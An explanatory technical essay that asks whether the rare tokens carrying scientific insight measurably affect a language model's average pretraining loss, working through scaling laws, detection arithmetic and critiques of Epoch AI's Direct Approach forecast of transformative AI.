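# Whether the tokens that carry scientific insight affect a language model's average pretraining loss

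## How rare tokens enter an average loss

Pretraining is the long first stage of a large language model's training. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes it as learning to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large body of unstructured text. The pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts, averaged over every token in a collection of text. The model learns some grammar, chemistry and proof because they help it predict the next token, not because anyone teaches them separately. Its developers track the average loss, which falls as the predictions improve.

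The average loss falls along smooth curves, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, has used it to forecast when models will be able to do research. Nearly all text consists of function words, names, boilerplate and routine code. Only a tiny fraction consists of words in which a paper reports something its readers could not have guessed. Whether improvement on those words produces a detectable change in the average depends on how many there are, how much better a model gets at predicting them, and how precisely the average can be measured.

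### From one prediction to an average

At each position in a text the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss at that position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −ln p(next token | all the tokens before it)

A token's loss, measured in nats, is 0 if the model gave it a probability of 1, 0.69 if the probability was 0.5, and 4.61 if it was 0.01.

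Suppose a paper's introduction describes a newly isolated enzyme and ends with the sentence "We found that the enzyme cuts RNA". The scoring below uses invented probabilities and counts each word as one token.

| Token | Probability the model gave it | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| We | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| found | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| that | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| the | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| enzyme | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| cuts | 0.05 | 3.00 |
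| RNA | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The losses add up to 13.35 nats, or an average of 1.91 per token. This average is called the cross-entropy, and when it is taken over a whole collection of text, it is the aggregate loss. The exponential of the average is the perplexity. Here it is 6.7, which means the model's average uncertainty was equal to that of a choice among 6.7 equally likely tokens.

If a better model gives "RNA" a probability of 20 percent instead of 1 percent and the other probabilities stay the same, the loss on that token drops by about 3 nats (ln 20 ≈ 3). The sentence's average loss drops from 1.91 to 1.48 and its perplexity from 6.7 to 4.4. The effect is large because the sentence has only seven tokens.

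### Reducible and irreducible loss

Even a perfect language model would have some average loss, because text has some intrinsic unpredictability, as *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) notes in passing. For example, if the preceding text left RNA and DNA equally likely as the next word, the best possible model would give each a probability of one half and have a loss of 0.69 nats on that word, whichever it was.

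The irreducible loss is the average of this remainder over all tokens, known in information theory as the entropy of the text. The reducible loss is the rest of the loss, and it equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) interprets the fitted constants of its loss curves as estimates of the irreducible loss, under assumptions about infinite data and computing power. In *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), the loss also approaches the text's entropy per token as the model learns to use more of the preceding text.

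The loss on a new scientific result falls on both sides of this division. Part of it comes from a lack of insight, since a reader who understood enough about enzymes would find "RNA" less surprising. The rest comes from a fact about the world that nothing earlier in the text settles, and even a model with perfect scientific judgement would still have that loss.

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how the aggregate loss falls as training grows. For a single resource X, such as the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) or the amount of computing, the usual form is

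L(X) = L∞ + A · X^(−α)

where L∞ is the irreducible loss and the second term is the reducible part, which shrinks toward zero as X grows. *Scaling Learned Image Compression Models up to 1 Billion* (2025) takes this form over from language models to image compression, with the same entropy and divergence behind the two terms. When model size N and the number of training tokens D both vary, a common version gives each its own term:

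L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here E is again the irreducible loss, and researchers estimate A, B, α and β from a series of training runs.

The floor can be hard to find in practice. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe training Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens. Its loss on held-out text ended at 2.580 nats. A power law with no constant term, 3.44 · T^(−0.050) with T in billions of training tokens, fitted the loss curve well (R² = 0.93). They could not identify a constant floor from the data, so we don't know how much of the 2.580 nats a better model could remove.

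### The average as a weighted sum

Sort all tokens into groups in any way that puts each token in exactly one group. If group g makes up a share s of the text and has a mean loss ℓ, the aggregate loss is the sum of the products:

L = s₁ℓ₁ + s₂ℓ₂ + s₃ℓ₃ + …

When two models are compared on the same text, each group's share of the tokens stays the same and only its loss changes. A group's contribution to the drop in average loss is therefore its share multiplied by the drop in its own loss. In the enzyme sentence, "RNA" makes up one seventh of the tokens and its loss falls by 3 nats, so it contributes 0.43 nats, the entire drop from 1.91 to 1.48.

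A large difference in loss on a small share of the text may barely change the average. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) provides an example from a German consortium's choice of training data for its German–English model, Soofi S. The paper reports a series of small trial models that shared the same relative make-up of English text and differed only in the remainder, which was mostly German and made up about 7 percent of the total in most of them. One trial model drew its German text entirely from PDF documents. On the German tests it scored 0.851 bits per byte (loss in binary logarithms per byte of text), compared with 0.796 for the mixture the team eventually chose. On the English tests the scores were 0.805 and 0.800. The failure is obvious in the German score. Weighted by German's share of the training text, however,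 the German gap of 0.055 shrinks to about 0.004, slightly less than the weighted English gap, although the unweighted English gap was only one-eleventh as large.

Developers also choose how much of the training data comes from each source. *Olmo 3* (2025), the paper on a family of openly documented models, describes a pool of 9.31 trillion tokens in which papers from the preprint server arXiv made up 0.23 percent and web pages on mathematics 0.37 percent. In Dolma 3 Mix, the 5.93 trillion tokens used for training, repetition and selection had raised these shares to 0.86 and 2.56 percent. An average loss therefore depends on the mixture it is measured on, and two models' losses are comparable only on the same text.

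### Which tokens count as research

Developers of open models publish the composition of their training text, so the share of scientific material is easy to look up, though only in the categories each team uses.

| Training text | Categories closest to science | Combined share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 Mix (*Olmo 3*) | academic PDFs 13.6%, arXiv 0.86%, mathematical web pages 2.56% | 17.0% |
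| Soofi S, main phase (Droste and colleagues) | academic 7.77%, mathematics 6.11% | 13.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, an Nvidia model (as listed by Droste and colleagues) | academic 4.1%, mathematics 6.4% | 10.5% |
| Open-1B (Donaghy and colleagues) | science and mathematics 8.0% | 8.0% |

These categories are loose. The academic part of Soofi S consists of two large collections of text from PDF files, and the table omits a further 10.27 percent of its main phase, which is instruction-style material on science and mathematics. In the Open-1B mix, the 8 percent combines arXiv papers, mathematical web pages and mathematical code in a ratio of 29 to 15 to 11, so papers alone make up about 4 percent. Ordinary web pages, which make up three quarters of Dolma 3 Mix, also contain science. *Organize the Web* (2025) sorts web pages separately by topic, with mathematics placed under science and technology,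 and by format, meaning style and venue. Counting pages about science would give a different total from counting documents written as scientific papers. Still, roughly a twelfth to a sixth of the training text is scientific according to the labels in use.

That figure uses the broadest definition of "research-relevant token", which includes every token in a scientific text. It far overcounts the tokens that carry insight, because a paper consists largely of definitions, citations, descriptions of apparatus and phrases such as "as shown above". A model can predict most of these without understanding the argument.

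A narrower definition counts only the steps of a derivation, where predicting the next line correctly requires following the reasoning. The narrowest counts only the words that state a new conclusion. There appears to be no published count of either, but the document totals in *Olmo 3* allow a rough estimate. Its mix contains 83.8 million academic PDFs with 805 billion tokens, or about 9,600 tokens each. In the table below, the per-document figures after the first row are assumptions chosen only to show the scale.

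| Reading | Tokens counted per document | Total in the mix | Frequency among all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any token in an academic PDF | 9,600 | 805 billion | 1 in 7 |
| Steps of a derivation | 1,000 | 84 billion | 1 in 71 |
| The sentence that states the new conclusion | 30 | 2.5 billion | 1 in 2,400 |
| Only the deciding words of that sentence | 3 | 250 million | 1 in 24,000 |
| The same, if one document in ten has a new conclusion | 3 in every tenth document | 25 million | 1 in 240,000 |

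The last row is probably the most realistic of the narrow ones. The crawler that gathered these PDFs concentrated on academic sites and paper repositories, but a PDF from a university could as easily be a syllabus or lecture notes as report a discovery. The count falls by a factor of about 32,000 from the first row to the last. People who agree about everything a model does can therefore disagree about whether research-relevant tokens matter to its loss, because one means the first row and another means the last.

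### An illustrative detection problem

Take insight tokens to be 1 in 100,000, between the last two rows, and suppose that a new model improves on each of them by 3 nats, as with "RNA" above. Their contribution to the average is

0.00001 × 3 = 0.00003 nats

All of these numbers are illustrative. The second half of Open-1B's training lowered its held-out loss from 2.63 to 2.58. That fall of 0.05 nats is roughly 1,700 times the effect of the whole improvement on insight tokens. Donaghy and colleagues report the final loss to three decimals, and the improvement on insight tokens would change the fifth.

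A larger test set can measure an average more finely. The efficient way is to let the old and the new model score the same tokens and take the difference in loss at each one, because a token that is hard for both then cancels out. Suppose these paired differences have a spread (standard deviation) of 1 nat and are independent of one another. Their mean over n tokens then has a standard error of 1/√n nats. By a common convention an effect counts as detected when it is at least three standard errors from zero, "three sigma", which requires

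n = (3 × 1 / 0.00003)² = 100,000² = 10 billion tokens

That is one fortieth of Open-1B's training data, and all of it would have to be text that neither model had seen. The true requirement would be higher, because tokens from the same document share a subject and an author, so their differences tend to be correlated. The spread of 1 nat is also a guess, which can be compared with the spread of per-token losses that researchers have measured in the Pythia models, another openly released family.

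Suppose someone marks 10,000 insight tokens in a set of papers. Over these tokens alone, the average improvement is 3 nats with a standard error of 0.01 nats, which puts it 300 standard errors from zero. A random sample of one billion tokens would also contain about 10,000 insight tokens, with the same improvement on them. Averaged over that whole sample, however, the improvement would be less than one standard error, because the other 999,990,000 tokens add noise but no improvement.

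An improvement is much easier to detect under broader readings of "scientific insight". If the steps of derivations make up 1 token in 71 and a model improves by only 0.1 nats on each of those tokens, the average loss falls by 0.0014 nats, which can be detected with about 4.5 million test tokens. The number of test tokens required is proportional to the inverse square of the insight tokens' share of the text, so the choice of reading matters more than any refinement of the statistics.

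Some developers already score selected tokens separately. The evaluation suite in *Olmo 3* includes a "masked perplexity", computed only on difficult-to-learn tokens in records of conversations between people and chatbots. For scientific papers, the most laborious step would be marking the tokens, since a person or another model would have to decide which words carry the insight.

### Contribution, attribution and correlation

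The detection example tests whether the contribution of insight tokens exceeds the error in measuring the average loss, but only for one set of numbers. Real shares, gains and spreads may differ, and a test on a fixed set of text is far more sensitive than a glance at a training curve. Open-1B's smoothed training loss was 2.56 after 150 billion tokens, 2.66 after 250 billion and 2.56 again after 300 billion. Donaghy and colleagues attribute these swings to variation in the text the model was being trained on, and the loss on their fixed held-out set fell at every checkpoint they list.

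Even a reliably measured fall in the average loss does not show that the insight tokens improved, because the average combines many groups of tokens. A fall of 0.00003 nats could come from a 3-nat gain on 1 token in 100,000, or from a gain of 0.0006 nats on commas, if commas are 5 percent of the text. More test data would make the average more precise but would not show how much each group contributed. Much larger changes can be ambiguous too. The training loss of Soofi S dropped sharply after about 20 trillion tokens, when the team switched to a higher-quality data mixture and also began to lower the learning rate, the size of the model's adjustments at each step. Droste and colleagues attribute the drop to the new data while noting that it followed the learning rate, and the loss curve alone cannot separate the two effects.

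The average loss might still correlate well with research ability, even if that ability barely affects it, because both improve as the model as a whole improves. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) describes learning in a way that would produce this correlation. It treats text as a very long list of patterns and writes the reducible loss as a sum over them, with each pattern's frequency multiplied by the model's remaining error on it. The frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the k-th most common pattern has a frequency proportional to k^(−a), with a greater than 1. Training moves the frontier of learned patterns down the list, from common patterns to rare ones.

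In the simplest version of this picture, a model has learned the K most common patterns and no others. The reducible loss is then proportional to the combined frequency of the remaining patterns, which shrinks roughly as K^(−(a−1)). Anyone who knows the loss and its irreducible floor can calculate K and so identify which rare patterns the model has learned, including those far too rare to change the loss noticeably themselves. A forecaster who had seen research ability appear at a certain K could calculate the loss at which to expect it.

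The inference holds only if frequency determines the order in which models learn. A derivation step may be rare only because few people write it down, yet easy to learn once a model knows the surrounding algebra. Another step may be common in textbooks but still hard to learn. Developers can also teach a rare skill directly, with selected data or in later stages of training, and barely change the average pretraining loss. A correlation measured on past models therefore supports a forecast only if future models acquire their research ability in the same way.

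## Epoch AI's forecast of research ability from average loss

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) proposed a way to use average loss to forecast when language models will match human experts at a task. Epoch AI, where both worked, calls the method the Direct Approach. Barnett and Besiroglu want to forecast transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, and their main example of a transformative task is scientific research.

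Matthew Barnett had tried a simpler version in 2021. He extended the trend in perplexity until it met an estimate of "human-level" perplexity, which he equated with the entropy of text. Under a scaling law, no finite amount of computing power brings a model down to that level. In a companion post, *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett explains that the Direct Approach instead estimates how far above that level a model can remain and still do the work.

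The method assumes that "indistinguishability implies competence". If a judge cannot tell a model's papers from those of scientists, the model must be at least as good as the scientists at producing such papers, because the judge would notice any lack of skill. Alan Turing's imitation game relies on the same idea. Barnett also uses the ability to write high-quality papers as a proxy for the ability to do research, since writing a good and honest paper normally requires forming hypotheses, designing experiments and collecting data.

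Imitating scientists perfectly is sufficient for doing science but not necessary. A Go program, for example, can be better than any human and still play in a recognisably inhuman way. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore present the training that perfect imitation would take as an upper bound on the training needed to do science.

### From the loss to the number of tokens a judge needs

Let p be the distribution of text that people write and q the distribution the model assigns. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

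D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) · ln(p(x) / q(x))

where the sum runs over every possible continuation x. Suppose scientists would write "RNA" at some point 20 percent of the time and the model gives it a probability of 1 percent. Someone who reads "RNA" there gains ln(0.20/0.01), or about 3 nats, of evidence that a scientist wrote the text. D is the average evidence per token over everything people write. It equals the reducible loss, so a scaling law yields a value of D for any amount of training.

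Now take an ideal judge, who knows both distributions exactly and reads an anonymous text one token at a time. The judge starts at even odds and keeps a running total of the evidence. At a confidence level of 90 percent, the judge stops when the total reaches +2.20 nats, which is ln(0.9/0.1), and names a human, or when it reaches −2.20 and names the model. For human-written text the judge will be right nine times in ten, so the expected total at the moment of stopping is

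0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20 = 1.76 nats

Each token adds D nats on average, and the expected number of tokens is therefore

k = 1.76 / D

This is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald described in 1945. No other procedure reaches the same confidence with fewer tokens on average. The formula assumes that the total is exactly at the threshold when the judge stops. It also assumes that language is stationary (its statistics do not change over time) and ergodic (one long enough sample reveals those statistics). Barnett and Besiroglu concede that real language is neither, since a word can depend on something arbitrarily far back, but they consider the approximation useful.

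### The length of a paper and the slowness of human judges

Barnett and Besiroglu define a model's k-performance as the number of tokens a judge needs to tell its output from a human's. In their example, a grandmaster needs to see 250 moves to tell a chess program's play from another grandmaster's. Very few games last that long, so the program can't be told from a grandmaster in almost any single game, and it probably plays about as well as one.

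For each task, the forecaster has to choose a horizon, the length of output over which the most complex reasoning should appear. Barnett takes the k-horizon for research to be roughly the length of a scientific paper, between 3,000 and 10,000 words. A commenter on *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* doubted this choice because equations that describe nature are short, yet finding them may require someone to keep far more in mind than the finished paper contains. With a horizon of 10,000 tokens, D must fall to 1.76/10,000, or about 0.00018 nats per token, before an ideal judge needs a whole paper to reach a verdict.

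No human judge is ideal, so the method divides the evidence a person takes from each token by a constant, the human slowdown factor S. This raises the number of tokens to 1.76 × S / D. Barnett and Besiroglu also describe a judge who notices only a random fraction 1/S of the evidence and updates correctly on it, which gives the same expected result.

Epoch AI had no measurement of S. It proposed an experiment in which volunteers would reveal a text word by word, stop when they were 90 percent sure whether a person or a model wrote it, and earn rewards for speed and calibration. Without data from that experiment, Epoch AI polled its staff, whose answers gave a distribution with a 15th percentile near 10 and an 85th near 289. The later, interactive version of the forecast uses a median of 53 and calls S perhaps the most subjective parameter of all.

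### From the horizon to training compute

Barnett and Besiroglu converted the required D into training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), using the scaling law that DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022 in their work on the Chinchilla model. Under that law, reducible loss falls as compute to the power −0.154 if a developer divides the compute optimally between parameters and data. The horizon grows as compute to the power 0.154, so a tenfold longer horizon takes about 3 million times the compute.

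With the constants published in 2022, Chinchilla's reducible loss is about 0.25 nats. (Epoch AI lists one constant as 306 where the original paper has 406, which would lower the loss to 0.23.) In April 2024, Besiroglu and other Epoch researchers refitted the scaling law to data they had read off the original paper's charts and concluded that the published constants did not fit that data. Their new constants give a reducible loss of about 0.16 nats.

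With a reducible loss of 0.25 nats, an ideal judge would recognise Chinchilla's text after 7 tokens, and a human judge who is 53 times slower would do so after about 370. For the human judge to need 10,000 tokens, the reducible loss must shrink by a factor of 27, which takes about 2 billion times Chinchilla's compute, or roughly 10^33 FLOP. Barnett's own central estimate was 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and he thought 10^40 FLOP was a reasonable hard upper bound.

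### Whether the limit covers rare tokens

Suppose a 10,000-token paper contains five insight tokens and the model's reducible loss on each is 3 nats. Reducible loss is the part of the loss that comes from the gap between the model and the true distribution of human papers.

These five tokens supply 15 nats of evidence. The ideal judge needs only 1.76 nats for the entire paper, so a single token of this kind would exceed that threshold even if the model were perfect on all the others. At the limit, then, the criterion does cover insight tokens, although they make up only 1 in 2,000 of the paper's tokens, because the judge adds up evidence over the whole paper.

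The protection weakens quickly above the limit. The mean gap of any group of tokens is at least zero, because no model can predict human text better than its true distribution does. If a group with share f has a mean gap g, the product f × g cannot exceed the average gap D, and so

g ≤ D / f

The table applies this bound to the five insight tokens, for which f is 0.0005. Its last column gives the gap the model could have on each of them if it predicted the other 9,995 tokens perfectly.

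| Model's position | Average gap D, in nats per token | Evidence in one paper, in nats | Largest gap on each insight token, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the limit for an ideal judge | 0.00018 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| At the limit for a judge with slowdown 9.84 | 0.0017 | 17 | 3.5 |
| At the limit for a judge with slowdown 53 | 0.0093 | 93 | 19 |
| Chinchilla, 2024 constants | 0.16 | 1,600 | 320 |
| Chinchilla, 2022 constants | 0.25 | 2,500 | 500 |

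At a gap of 0.35 nats, the model gives the right token about 70 percent of the probability it should have, and at 19 nats it gives less than a hundred-millionth. On either set of constants, Chinchilla's average therefore guarantees nothing about how well it predicted the insight tokens. This isn't evidence that Chinchilla predicted them badly, because the bound describes the worst case and most of Chinchilla's gap was presumably on other tokens.

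The human slowdown factor weakens the forecast more than Chinchilla's distance from the limit does. Any slowdown above 8.5 raises the budget past 15 nats, which is enough to cover the five insight tokens. Epoch AI's 15th percentile for the factor is 9.84. So for nearly the whole range that Epoch considers plausible, a model could lose 3 nats on every insight token in a paper and still satisfy the numerical criterion.

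A real referee might well catch such a model. An expert reading a proof looks first at the step it depends on, and is less likely to miss a problem there than a misplaced comma. The definition of k-performance even allows a judge with special tools and unlimited time. But the calculation discounts evidence from every token by the same factor, and the proposed experiment with volunteers would measure how quickly people recognise machine text in general, not how quickly a specialist notices a missing idea.

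Even the ideal judge's limit is less strict than it appears, because the training loss measures D(p‖q), the rate at which evidence accumulates in text that people wrote. In the model's own text, evidence accumulates at a different rate, D(q‖p), which the loss does not measure. For example, a model could imitate scientists perfectly except that, with a probability of 0.00018 at each token, it writes a word no scientist would use there. Its reducible loss would be 0.00018 nats, exactly at the limit, yet a 10,000-token paper from it would contain nearly two such words on average.

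Confirming from a measured loss that a model had reached the limit would also require knowing the irreducible loss to about four decimal places. The 2022 and 2024 constants give reducible losses for Chinchilla that differ by about 0.09 nats, roughly 500 times the limit. Another commenter questioned whether the fitted constant is the entropy of text or only the lowest loss that one architecture can reach on one dataset. Barnett replied that the two should be equal for a sufficiently flexible class of models, though he expected the limited context of real models to keep them from reaching the true entropy.

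### One average for science and everything else

The calculations so far take D to be the average gap on scientific papers, which the judge would read, but Chinchilla's law describes the loss on internet text. If papers make up a tenth of that text, an average gap of 0.00018 nats over all of it could mean a gap of 0.0018 nats on papers, or about 18 nats for a paper of 10,000 tokens. Even the ideal judge's limit would then no longer constrain the five insight tokens.

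The commenter who questioned the floor also saw no reason why the loss on "random internet text" should match the loss on papers, and suspected that the scaling laws differ too. Barnett basically agreed. He said he would love to know how models scale on scientific tasks but had no data on this, and that he was offering a method more than a conclusion.

Later research supplies part of what he lacked. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* found shifted power laws that relate the losses of models trained on different datasets, and a model's loss on its pretraining data to its loss on other text. It reports that these curves held at 20 times the largest compute budget used to fit them. A forecaster could in principle use such a curve to estimate loss on papers from loss on web text. However, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, found that the choice of pretraining data determines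 the relation between losses, while model size, optimisation settings and tokenizer do not. A developer who changes the data mixture would therefore need a new curve.

Another commenter objected that AI companies have probably already trained on all the scientific papers they can get. If they now add text that has little to do with science, the overall loss could keep falling while scientific ability stays the same. Barnett did not reply to this comment.

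A hypothetical example shows how the forecast would go wrong. Suppose papers make up a tenth of the test text and a model has a gap of 0.25 nats on all of it. Its successor trains on much more non-scientific text and cuts its gap on that text to 0.15 nats but does not improve on papers. The average gap drops to 0.16 nats, so the horizon for a judge with a slowdown of 53 rises from about 370 tokens to about 580, even though the horizon on papers is still about 370.

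The objection weakens as the average approaches zero, because eventually a model can improve only on the papers, but every measured loss is far from that point. The objection also assumes that other text teaches a model nothing useful for science, which is doubtful for mathematics and code and more plausible for advertising copy. The quality of the text matters as well as its subject. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 models on 23 curated datasets to study how removing duplicates, filtering, and rewriting text with a language model affect scaling. The law that Barnett and Besiroglu extrapolated over many orders of magnitude has no term for the subject or quality of the text.

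### New discoveries and old knowledge

The commenter who raised the difference between domains also worried that the formula might measure only an ability to rehash coherently what people already know, because significant new papers go beyond all previous ones and so are not samples from the distribution of existing papers. Barnett called this a good point, but replied that he wanted to estimate how hard it is to train a model to think reliably over long sequences, not how hard it is to copy a distribution exactly. He pointed out that GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022, already wrote novel poems, although one might have expected it to stay within its training distribution.

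This reply bases the forecast on a correlation between average loss and general skill. The original argument doesn't depend on a theory of how models learn, because a small enough divergence rules out a defect. The reply may be right, but the KL calculation doesn't support it. A novel poem is also weak evidence about scientific discovery, because a poem doesn't have to be true.

Another participant in the discussion thought that perplexity does not distinguish the ability to recall and recombine memorised knowledge from the ability to produce new insights, and this is true of the average loss. He drew on the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who contrasts knowing how to do many things with being able to work out how to do something new. He proposed a benchmark that would give a model only the information available to Newton before he found his laws of motion and test whether it arrives at equivalent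 ones. Barnett did not reply to this comment either.

A commenter named Rick argued that most science requires observing the world, and that a model that only reads text might need another kind of training, with different scaling behaviour. He wondered whether some of the "irreducible" loss would become reducible for a model that could run experiments. Barnett agreed that science takes more than thinking well. His forecast concerned reliable reasoning, and he said it was questionable to assume that transformative effects would follow.

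Barnett himself listed several weaknesses in his framework, including that cross-entropy loss may reveal little about a model's abilities and that forecasters may ultimately need benchmark results instead. But *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reanalysed existing data and found that performance on downstream tasks scaled predictably in only 39 percent of cases, and that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment sometimes altered the trend completely. In the post, Barnett said his framework would most likely prove useless for forecasting transformative AI. He still preferred it to the best-known alternative, Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model, which estimates training requirements by comparison with brains and evolution.

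### Sempere's review and Epoch's later model

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, reviewed the report for Epoch in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Sempere, 2023). He found the approach elegant and recommended publication, but he identified three auxiliary assumptions, all relevant to rare tokens.

He disliked the assumption that a judge's certainty ends up close to the threshold. The assumption fails if a model's output is almost always indistinguishable from a human's but occasionally contains a clear tell, as when an image generator draws a deformed hand. Suppose one paper in ten contains a blunder worth 10 nats and the other nine contain no evidence. The average is 1 nat per paper, so the formula, which treats the evidence as evenly spread, predicts a verdict after 1.8 papers. The judge would have to read about ten papers to reach the first blunder.

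Sempere also wondered whether texts that contain novel discoveries are ergodic, since a model's training data does not include papers that nobody has written yet. He was uncertain about this but did not expect either assumption to introduce much error. A commenter under Barnett's post was more worried, arguing that text depends on events outside it and that ignoring this probably biases the forecast toward earlier dates.

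The slowdown factor irritated Sempere most, because a judge who knew they were slow could estimate the factor and correct for it. He suspected that people also misread which way evidence points, taking signs of a human author as signs of a machine. He summed up the result as a conditional forecast of an upper bound on the compute needed, and wanted the report to make its conditions more obvious.

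Epoch AI later built the interactive version, which adds projections of investment, hardware and algorithmic progress. As of its last revision in March 2024, it still used the 2022 scaling law, which Epoch acknowledged came from internet data rather than scientific data. The default horizon had an 80 percent interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, anchored to an average paper length of about 5,600 tokens. Because the method yields a "soft" upper bound, Epoch shifted the compute requirements downward, multiplying their distance from 10^25 FLOP by 5/7 on what appears to be a logarithmic scale. The model's probability of transformative AI was 57 percent by 2030 and 85 percent by 2050, with a median of 2029. Epoch said these outputs were not its authors' all-things-considered views.

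## Abilities that keep improving after the loss has nearly levelled off

Barnett and Besiroglu's method places research ability within roughly a hundredth of a nat of the irreducible loss, where the loss curve looks flat. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, by Tom Henighan and colleagues at OpenAI, image models kept getting better at recognising what pictures show after their prediction loss had nearly stopped falling. A developer who concluded from the flat curve that more training was pointless would have been wrong in that case.

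### Image models that predict pixels

Henighan and colleagues trained models of many sizes on about 100 million web images, which they had shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so one image becomes a sequence of 3,072 tokens, which the model predicts one at a time. For a model with N parameters, the fitted loss in nats per token is

L(N) = 2.20 + (N / 63)^(−0.13)

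The table gives the values of this formula at four sizes.

| Parameters | Reducible loss | Total loss | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 thousand | 0.384 | 2.584 | |
| 1 million | 0.284 | 2.484 | 0.099 |
| 10 million | 0.211 | 2.411 | 0.074 |
| 100 million | 0.156 | 2.356 | 0.055 |

Each tenfold increase in size, including the last, lowers the reducible loss by 26 percent. The total loss looks flat, falling by only 2.3 percent in the last increase, because most of it is irreducible.

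The researchers then fine-tuned the models, which means they trained them further, to classify pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, also at 32 by 32 pixels. They removed each model's output layer, averaged the activity of its last remaining layer over all pixels, and fed the result into a new one-layer classifier. This training could change all the weights. For comparison, they trained identical networks on classification alone, starting from random weights.

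Pretraining made almost no difference to small models but helped large ones greatly. The classification loss and error rate of the pretrained models both fell as a power law of model size. Both kept following that power law above 10 million parameters, where the pixel-prediction loss was already approaching its floor. The networks without pretraining began to overfit at much smaller sizes, learning their training pictures too specifically to do well on new ones.

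### Why the late gains might hold most of the meaning

Henighan and colleagues concluded that much important semantic information lies in the "last few bits" above the irreducible loss. Some arithmetic shows how this could be true. They estimated the irreducible loss at 6,806 nats per image, most of which presumably comes from the exact shade of each pixel. An ImageNet label, which picks one of 1,000 classes, carries at most 6.9 nats (ln 1,000). Giving a perfect model the label in advance would therefore reduce its average loss per image by at most about a thousandth.

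In the same study, models with about a billion parameters, trained on pictures together with their captions, extracted about 8 nats of information about a picture from an average caption, or roughly a thousandth of the loss on the picture's pixels. Many web captions have little to do with the picture, so a careful description might provide several times as much information and still hardly affect the average loss.

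But the phrase "last few bits" understates the remaining gap. At 10 million parameters, the reducible loss of 0.211 nats per token adds up to about 650 nats per image, and at 100 million parameters to about 480. This 170-nat improvement is about 25 times the information in a class label, so most of it could have come from better predictions of texture and lighting, even if it also included everything the models learned about objects.

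Henighan and colleagues also suggest another explanation, that pretraining acts as a regulariser and lets a larger network use its extra capacity without overfitting. The larger network might then classify better because of that capacity, and the small late fall in pixel loss would accompany the improvement without causing it. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because model size and pixel loss changed together.

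The researchers also checked whether the average loss hid different trends for different images. They scored 1,000 test images with every model and found that loss on the easiest, typical and hardest images followed the same kind of curve. As models grew from 100,000 to 400 million parameters, the loss improved most on complex, colourful scenes with people or crowds and least on black-and-white pictures and plain backgrounds. They saw the same pattern of regular improvement in a quick inspection of random text passages. This makes it more plausible that an average can track progress on particular kinds of material. However, each image's loss is an average over 3,072 tokens, so loss on the few tokens that depend on recognising an object could still follow a different curve.

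### The last bits of text

The argument about late gains is more speculative for text, because Henighan and colleagues could not estimate the irreducible loss of language even from the largest models of the time. Gwern made the argument for text in the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* by describing what a model learns as its loss falls. The figures below are Gwern's rough estimates, in bits per character.

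| Loss | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing: every byte is equally likely |
| about 5 | Match the frequencies of letters and spaces |
| 3 to 4 | Spell words and use punctuation |
| just under 3 | Group words that tend to occur together |
| about 2 | Write sentences that begin to make sense |
| 1 to 2 | Sound human for a few sentences |
| about 0.7 | Predict text as well as a person does |

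Most of the fall in loss comes from spelling and word choice. Gwern considers the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that understands pronouns predicts "she", while one that does not must guess between "he" and "she", which adds one bit to its loss. The sentence has 73 characters, so the difference is about 0.014 bits per character, although no human reader would miss the error. If a story describes someone as alive and ten sentences later as dead, the mistake affects an even smaller share of the characters, and Gwern estimates that such errors add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

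Gwern sums this up as "The last bits are deepest". Once a model has learned the easy patterns, the remaining loss comes from passages that require logic, knowledge of causes or an understanding of other people's motives. Gwern compares this with human decisions. Nearly everyone makes nearly all of their decisions well, but one bad choice among millions can put a person in prison.

The argument is sound at the limit, for the same reason that Epoch AI's ideal judge would eventually notice missing insight, but it does not establish what a model learns next when it is still far from the limit. Gwern also raised this doubt, noting that a model might learn only surface patterns and more facts, or that the signal from logical reasoning might be so faint that learning it would take more text than exists.

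Gwern's reason for optimism was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. According to the essay, GPT-3 had half the loss of GPT-2, and a thousand times more computing power would lower the loss by only another 30 percent or so. The halving appears to come from mixing units. The figure for GPT-2, 3.3, is the binary logarithm of a perplexity of about 10, so it is in bits per token. The figure for GPT-3, 1.73, comes from a scaling law that Henighan and colleagues list in nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss is 2.3, so the drop was about 25 percent. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different test texts, but the correction makes the gain in ability look larger relative to the fall in loss, and it makes the predicted 30 percent drop look about as large as the previous one.

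### Whether the last bits come soon enough

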